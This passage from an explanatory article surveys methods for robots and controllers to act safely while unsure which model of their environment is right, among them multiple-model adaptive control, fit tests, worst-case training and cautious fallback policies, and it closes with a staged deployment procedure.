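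Mitta and colleagues didn't test a prior that was both confident and wrong, but its effect is easy to calculate. If an agent's prior was worth 100 imagined tries and put the chance of a particular sideways slip at 1%, but the real chance was 10%, the agent would need about 80 real tries before its estimate reached 5%. About eight of those tries would end in an unsafe square. In practice, the agent might start avoiding the move after the first accident, but it keeps separate estimates for each square, so it might have to learn the same lesson at the next one.

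### Controllers that follow the likeliest model

Control engineers have used likelihood to weight models since the 1960s. An early source is Magill's 1965 paper *Optimal Adaptive Estimation of Sampled Stochastic Processes*, which *Minimax Performance Limits for Multiple-Model Estimation* (2023) cites. The usual method runs several Kalman filters side by side, each assuming a different model. A Kalman filter estimates a system's state from noisy measurements and predicts the next measurement.

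Engineers then extended the idea from estimation to control (Fekri, Athans and Pascoal, 2006, *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*). They designed a controller for each model, averaged the controllers' commands using the posterior weights, and applied the result. Fekri and colleagues call this early approach purely ad hoc. It ignored errors that all the models shared, and researchers tried and failed to prove that it was always stable.

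The RMMAC method gives each model a controller that tolerates a stated range of errors. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, scoring each filter's latest prediction error with the same kind of normal likelihood that MLEMTRL uses for continuous states.

Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006), in *Robust Multiple Model Adaptive Control (RMMAC)*, tested it on two simulated carts joined by a spring of unknown stiffness. The controller had to hold one cart still by pushing the other, while a random force disturbed the first. Seven models covered the possible stiffnesses. The researchers also calculated what would happen if each controller ran with each model's range of stiffness:

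| Number of combinations | Result |
|---|---|
| 39 | Always stable |
| 4 | Stable or unstable, depending on the exact stiffness |
| 6 | Always unstable |

All the unstable combinations used a controller for a stiff spring on a much softer one, a mistake that could make the carts swing ever more widely. The controller for the softest spring was stable with all seven models because it pushed more gently, so mistaking a stiff spring for a soft one only weakened the control. Confusing neighbouring models did little harm. In one run near the border between two ranges, the weights took about 120 seconds to settle, but the cart stayed almost as still as it did with the right controller from the start.

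Fekri and colleagues started the system with 94% of the weight on the stiffest model, although the spring was actually soft. The right model began with 1%, so the wrong one led by only 4.5 nats in log odds. The carts oscillated briefly, and the weight on the right model approached 100% after about 20 seconds. At 1,000 measurements per second, that was about 20,000 measurements. A modest lead can last this long when each measurement carries little evidence.

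A harsher test held the weight on a wrong, unstable choice at 94% for 15 seconds. The prediction errors grew far beyond what the filters expected, and the weights then jumped rapidly between models because a Gaussian likelihood squares the errors. When errors are ten times as large as expected, a difference between two models that would usually change the log odds by 0.05 nats changes them by 5 nats. The system eventually became stable again but performed poorly until then. A variant of the method designed for highly uncertain disturbances performed much better.

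Rapid switching can itself be dangerous. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) warn in *Adaptive Control* that a system may become unstable when it switches between controllers, even if it would be stable with any one of them. One remedy is to switch only when another model leads by a clear margin. Another is to keep each controller in use for a minimum time, so that the disturbance from the last switch can die down. However, both remedies also delay the switch away from a dangerous controller.

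Fekri and colleagues observed no instability when the real disturbances or sensor noise differed only mildly from the assumptions. They say the method can, in rare circumstances, become unstable when the assumptions are severely violated. They add that papers on adaptive control seldom report such failures, so the published record probably understates how often they occur. In *Multiple-Model Adaptive Control With Set-Valued Observers*, Rosa, Silvestre and colleagues (2009) instead reject models outright when they can't account for the measurements.

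## How can a system act safely before it knows which model is right?

A robot can avoid relying on posterior weights by testing whether its leading model fits at all, choosing actions that would be acceptable under several models, or starting from a cautious policy and departing from it gradually.

### Does the leading model fit?

On deep sand, where steps average 0.3 m, the carpet model gets nearly all the weight even though it predicts steps of 0.6 m. To test the carpet model, the robot can divide each prediction error by 0.2 m, the standard deviation the model assumes, and square the result. If the carpet model were right, these squares would average 1. On the sand they average 1 + (0.3/0.2)² = 3.25.

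Over ten steps on real carpet, the squares add up to more than 23.2 only 1% of the time. On the sand, they do so about 81% of the time, so ten steps usually expose the model. Averaging the errors without squaring them works even better here, because the sand shortens every step. The table gives the chance that a test of this kind, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, rejects the best-fitting model:

| Real average step | Best-fitting model | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
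|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m (deep sand) | Carpet | 33% | 78% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.2 m (polished floor) | Hard floor | 12% | 37% | 72% | 97% |
| 1.05 m | Hard floor | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% |

On the polished floor, a robot that chose its speed based on the weights would usually start walking fast after about two steps, when the test has only a 12% chance of detecting the problem. If it walked slowly for 20 steps regardless of the weights, the chance would be 97%. With the penalties used earlier, those 20 slow steps add up to a penalty of 20, compared with 10,000 for a single fall.

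Different tests detect different faults. Suppose the floor is carpet, but the steps vary by 0.4 m instead of the 0.2 m that the carpet model assumes. After ten steps, the test on the average error rejects the model about 20% of the time, while the test on the squared errors rejects it 83% of the time. Neither test would help the car that has only braked gently. Both of its friction models predict gentle stops correctly, so either could pass any number of tests on gentle stops and still be wrong about an emergency stop.

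### Why the test has to stand outside Bayes' rule

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) argue that Bayes' rule can't replace such tests. An agent that learns only by Bayes' rule can never come to believe in a possibility its prior left out. It acts as if one of its models were exactly true, even though the statistician who built it knows that none is.

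One remedy is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis, but applying Bayes' rule then requires specifying how probable the data are under it. Gelman and Shalizi point out that including such a hypothesis can change the weights substantially. The flexible floor model is a hypothesis of this kind, and its lead of about 4 to 1 over the carpet model after three steps on sand depends on the range of average steps it allows. If the engineer had allowed averages of up to 20 m instead of 2 m, the carpet model would lead by more than 2 to 1 on the same data.

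Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new dataset with them, and repeats this many times. The next step is to choose a feature *T* of the data and calculate

P(*T*(simulated data) > *T*(observed data) | observed data).

If *T* measures misfit and this probability is tiny, the model rarely produces data that fit it as poorly as the real data do. The statistician can then reject the model without having a better one, just as physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. In Gelman's research on American elections, a check of this kind revealed a model's false assumption that income affected votes equally in every state. The researchers never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

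Significance tests are useful to a robot in a new building because its list of models is never complete. Some Bayesians see no place for these tests in their framework, arguing that the posterior already contains everything that can be learned from the data, but that argument assumes a complete list. A more practical problem with the tests is that they will reject any model given enough data. On the floor where steps average 1.05 m, the test would almost certainly reject the hard-floor model after 1,000 steps, although the error might not matter. Gelman and Shalizi therefore advise choosing tests that are sensitive to errors that would spoil the conclusions of interest. For a walking robot, those are the errors that could lead to a fall.

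### Discarding models instead of ranking them

Rosa and colleagues built a controller around rejection. Their method replaces probabilities with hard limits on how large disturbances and sensor errors can be. For each model, a set-valued observer keeps track of every state the system could be in:

possible states now = states the model can reach from the previous set ∩ states compatible with the latest measurement.

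If no state is left, no permitted disturbance can explain the data, and the method discards the model. It doesn't rank the remaining models. Each model covers a range of values for an unknown parameter and has a controller that works throughout that range. The method keeps its current controller until the data contradict the matching model, then switches to the next one.

Rosa and colleagues prove that the system remains stable. The current controller stabilises every system in its own range, so no system in that range could produce motion that grows without limit under limited disturbances. If the motion did grow that way, the data would contradict the model and the method would switch. With *N* models, it switches fewer than *N* times.

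The proof assumes that the real system lies in one of the ranges and that the limits on disturbances are correct. If the system lies outside all the ranges, the method may eventually discard every model. This would show that all the models are wrong, which posterior weights can't do, but the method has no controller for that situation.

A tighter limit rules out wrong models sooner but raises the risk of discarding the right one. Suppose the walking robot assumes that no step differs from the right model's average by more than 0.6 m. On deep sand, the robot then needs about 15 steps on average to rule out the carpet model. A limit of 0.4 m reduces this to about three steps, but about one step in 22 on real carpet also exceeds that limit, so on carpet the robot would soon discard the right model.

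In simulation, the method controlled a mass on a spring whose stiffness could lie in any of three ranges. When the stiffness was in the highest range, the method discarded the other two ranges after 1 and 1.5 seconds. All three controllers could stabilise this system, so the wrong ones only reduced performance. In a harder test, the system was unstable without control, and the method still reached the right controller within a second.

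Discarding a model that is only slightly wrong, or learning anything when the motion is small, can take much longer. Each update also took up to half a second to compute on a 2 GHz processor, while the controllers acted every millisecond. The system therefore uses its first controller for some time. Starting with the gentlest one would make sense, since in Fekri and colleagues' experiment the controller for the softest spring was stable with all seven models.

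### Training for the worst simulators

A robot can also prepare for several models at once. *EPOpt* does this by training a policy mainly on the simulators in which it performs worst:

1. Draw 240 simulators from the current distribution over settings.
2. Run the policy once in each.
3. Keep the 10% of runs with the lowest rewards.
4. Improve the policy using only those runs, then repeat.

Training begins with all the runs because using only the worst ones from the start made learning unstable. The table shows results for a simulated one-legged robot across many combinations of physical settings. A reward above 2,500 roughly means that the robot hopped for the whole run without falling.

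| Training | Average reward | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with the most likely settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Many simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Many simulators, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Many simulators, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Focusing on the worst 10% of runs lowered the average reward by only 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. But the 5th percentile was still well below 2,500, so the robot probably fell in more than one run in 20.

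In one of two experiments on what happens when the simulators are wrong, every training simulator had the same body mass, while friction and other settings varied. The policy still worked for a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Varying the other settings therefore partly protected the policy against an error in mass.

In the other experiment, the target's mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. The method updated the distribution after each attempt in the target. It needed five attempts to find a policy that could hop without falling, and 11 to find a good one, far fewer than the more than 20,000 that learning from scratch would have taken. But a physical robot could break during the first five attempts, and worst-case training doesn't protect it from conditions that its simulators almost never include.

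### A limit on the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use worst-case reasoning to limit the probability of harm from each action. They call each candidate model a theory and keep a theory if

its weight ≥ *α* × (its weight + the weights of all likelier theories).

The agent then takes the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the agent never underestimates the probability of harm.

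The proof relies on the fact that a true theory rarely loses much weight. The chance that its weight ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. For example, suppose the walking robot gives its two floor models equal weight and accepts a 1% chance of failure. It can set *α* just below 0.005, so it plans for carpet until the carpet model's weight falls to about 0.005. If the floor really is carpet, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%.

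On the polished floor, the robot usually drops the carpet model within two steps. Its estimate of harm then comes from the hard-floor model alone, however slippery the floor is. The guarantee doesn't apply because the true theory has a prior weight of zero, so no positive *α* is small enough. Tempered weights would delay the mistake but not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future methods might need only partial theories of the world.

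Adding more theories makes it more likely that one is right, but it also reduces the prior weight of each. An experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this effect. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. A hidden pattern determined the average rewards. The agent initially treated 1,024 patterns as equally likely, and one of them was always right.

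*α* would have to be below about 0.00005 to keep the chance of failure below 5%, and there is no guarantee for any *α* above 1/1,024. The agent rejected almost every action and earned little when *α* was low, but rarely rejected anything and often caused an explosion when *α* was high. At intermediate values, it did about as well as an agent that averaged the predicted harm over all the theories.

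Even an agent that knew the true pattern often caused explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Mitta and colleagues' bridge-crossing agent also correctly estimated a small risk and then took it repeatedly. A safety limit should therefore cover the whole task as well as each action.

### Counting unsafe trials

A method can also respond to actual safety failures instead of relying on a model to predict them. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to SafeOpt. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, changes *β*, SafeOpt's safety margin in standard deviations, after every trial. It keeps a running score:

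new score = old score + *η* × (*e* − target rate).

Here *e* is 1 if the last trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and *η* sets how strongly the method reacts. The margin *β* is 0 at a score of 0, about 1.6 at a score of 0.9, and infinite at a score of 1 or more. When the margin is infinite, the method returns to settings the engineer already knew to be safe.

This guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays within the allowed rate, even if SafeOpt's Gaussian process is completely wrong, though a bad model can still waste trials. The method requires accurate feedback on safety after each trial and at least one setting known to be safe. If the feedback is noisy, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided the engineer can limit the chance of large errors.

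Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP with a Gaussian process that assumed safety varied over distances three times as long as the true ones. When up to 10% of 20 trials were allowed to be unsafe, SafeOpt exceeded the limit, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within it and reached about 87.5% of the best possible performance. SAFE-BOCP also met its limits in a simulated chemical reaction and in film recommendations, where a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5.

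Allowing violations in 10% of trials is reasonable when a violation is a disappointing film, but not when it is a fall down the stairs. A lower rate makes the method very restrictive. Even at 10%, with 20 trials, *η* = 2 and a starting score of 0, if the first trial is unsafe, the method uses all 19 remaining trials on settings already known to be safe. The guarantee also counts every violation equally, whether it causes a slight stumble or a broken leg. Fiedler and colleagues' remedy aims for no violations, but it needs a correct limit on how steeply performance can change.

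### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a complete policy that is cautious but safe. Their method, SOOPER, learns a better policy and uses the cautious one as a fallback. Each episode has a safety budget, which is a limit on costs such as the energy of collisions. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

cost so far + predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback + penalty for the model's uncertainty,

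with later costs counting for less. It takes the action only if the total is below the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is also 4. A penalty of 1 gives a total of 9, so the robot goes ahead. A penalty of 3 gives 11, so the fallback takes over.

SOOPER trains the new policy inside its learned model. A practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better.

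Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Their assumptions are demanding:

- The noise is Gaussian.
- The engineer knows limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change.
- The engineer also knows a limit on the norm of the dynamics, similar to the one that SafeOpt needs.
- The uncertainty ranges contain the real dynamics.
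- The fallback is safe in the real environment.

The budget limits only the average cost, so it can still allow a rare, severe accident. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits for particular states as future work.

In one experiment, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a fallback that came from a simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER kept average costs within the budget and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. In five simulated tasks with altered dynamics, it also stayed within the budget and did at least as well as every other method that did so. It remained safe when random disturbances changed each command by up to a quarter of the maximum, although the fallback had not been trained with them.

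These are the most encouraging results for a robot in a new environment, because the fallback came from an imperfect simulator and still worked on real hardware. But every experiment started with a fallback that was conservative enough for the target environment, so none tested an unsafe fallback.

### The costs of caution

A fallback that is safe at one site can be dangerous at another. A self-driving car designed for American roads might respond to uncertainty by pulling over to the right, which in Britain or India could take it across oncoming traffic. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example just beyond a blind bend. Before deployment, designers can use the source models to check whether the fallback is safe, but only in the conditions those models describe.

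Caution can also stop a robot from doing its job, as it did for Bengio and colleagues' agent when *α* was low and for the two-legged robot that learned to walk on its knees.

Slow work is often the least serious of these drawbacks, but a robot needs a long time to build a safe record. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a fall. A few hundred uneventful steps therefore can't rule out a risk that would be serious over months of work. Engineers need models to predict rare accidents, even though they can't fully trust those models.

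### A staged deployment

Together, these methods suggest the following procedure. Researchers have tested several of its parts, but none of the studies described here tested the whole sequence.

1. Choose a fallback and check it against the target's own rules and hazards. Ask someone who knows the place to look for local differences that the source models may have missed. Wendl and colleagues tested a fallback from a simulator on a real car, but not a check of this kind.
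2. Begin with the fallback alone, and have a person ready to intervene, as in the London robotaxis. Set a minimum trial period in advance, so that a rapid rise in one model's weight can't end it early. The 20 slow steps in the floor example come from a calculation, not an experiment.
3. Test whether each source model fits, and discard those that don't. If none is left, stay with the fallback and learn a new model or a correction to an old one. Rosa and colleagues tested rejection in simulation. Yu and Liu used a detector of abnormal motion to trigger adaptation on a real robot, but did not test whether staying with a fallback would have been safer.
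4. Allow a new action only if every remaining plausible model predicts an acceptable risk over the whole task. Bengio and colleagues tested a limit per action in a small simulation, but not a limit for the whole task.
5. If the remaining models disagree about an important action, look for a gentle test that distinguishes them and carry it out where a failure would do little harm. Sobanbabu and colleagues used informative motions on a real robot to fit a simulator, but not to decide whether an action was safe.
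6. Increase speed, load and working area in small steps. Return to the fallback whenever the predicted cost would exceed the safety budget. Wendl and colleagues tested this switching rule on the real car, but not a gradual increase in speed, load or area.
7. Keep testing the fit on recent data. Return to step 2 if the test fails or the robot enters a new kind of place, even if one model still has nearly all the weight. Neither this rule nor the best length for the recent record has been the subject of a robot experiment in these studies.
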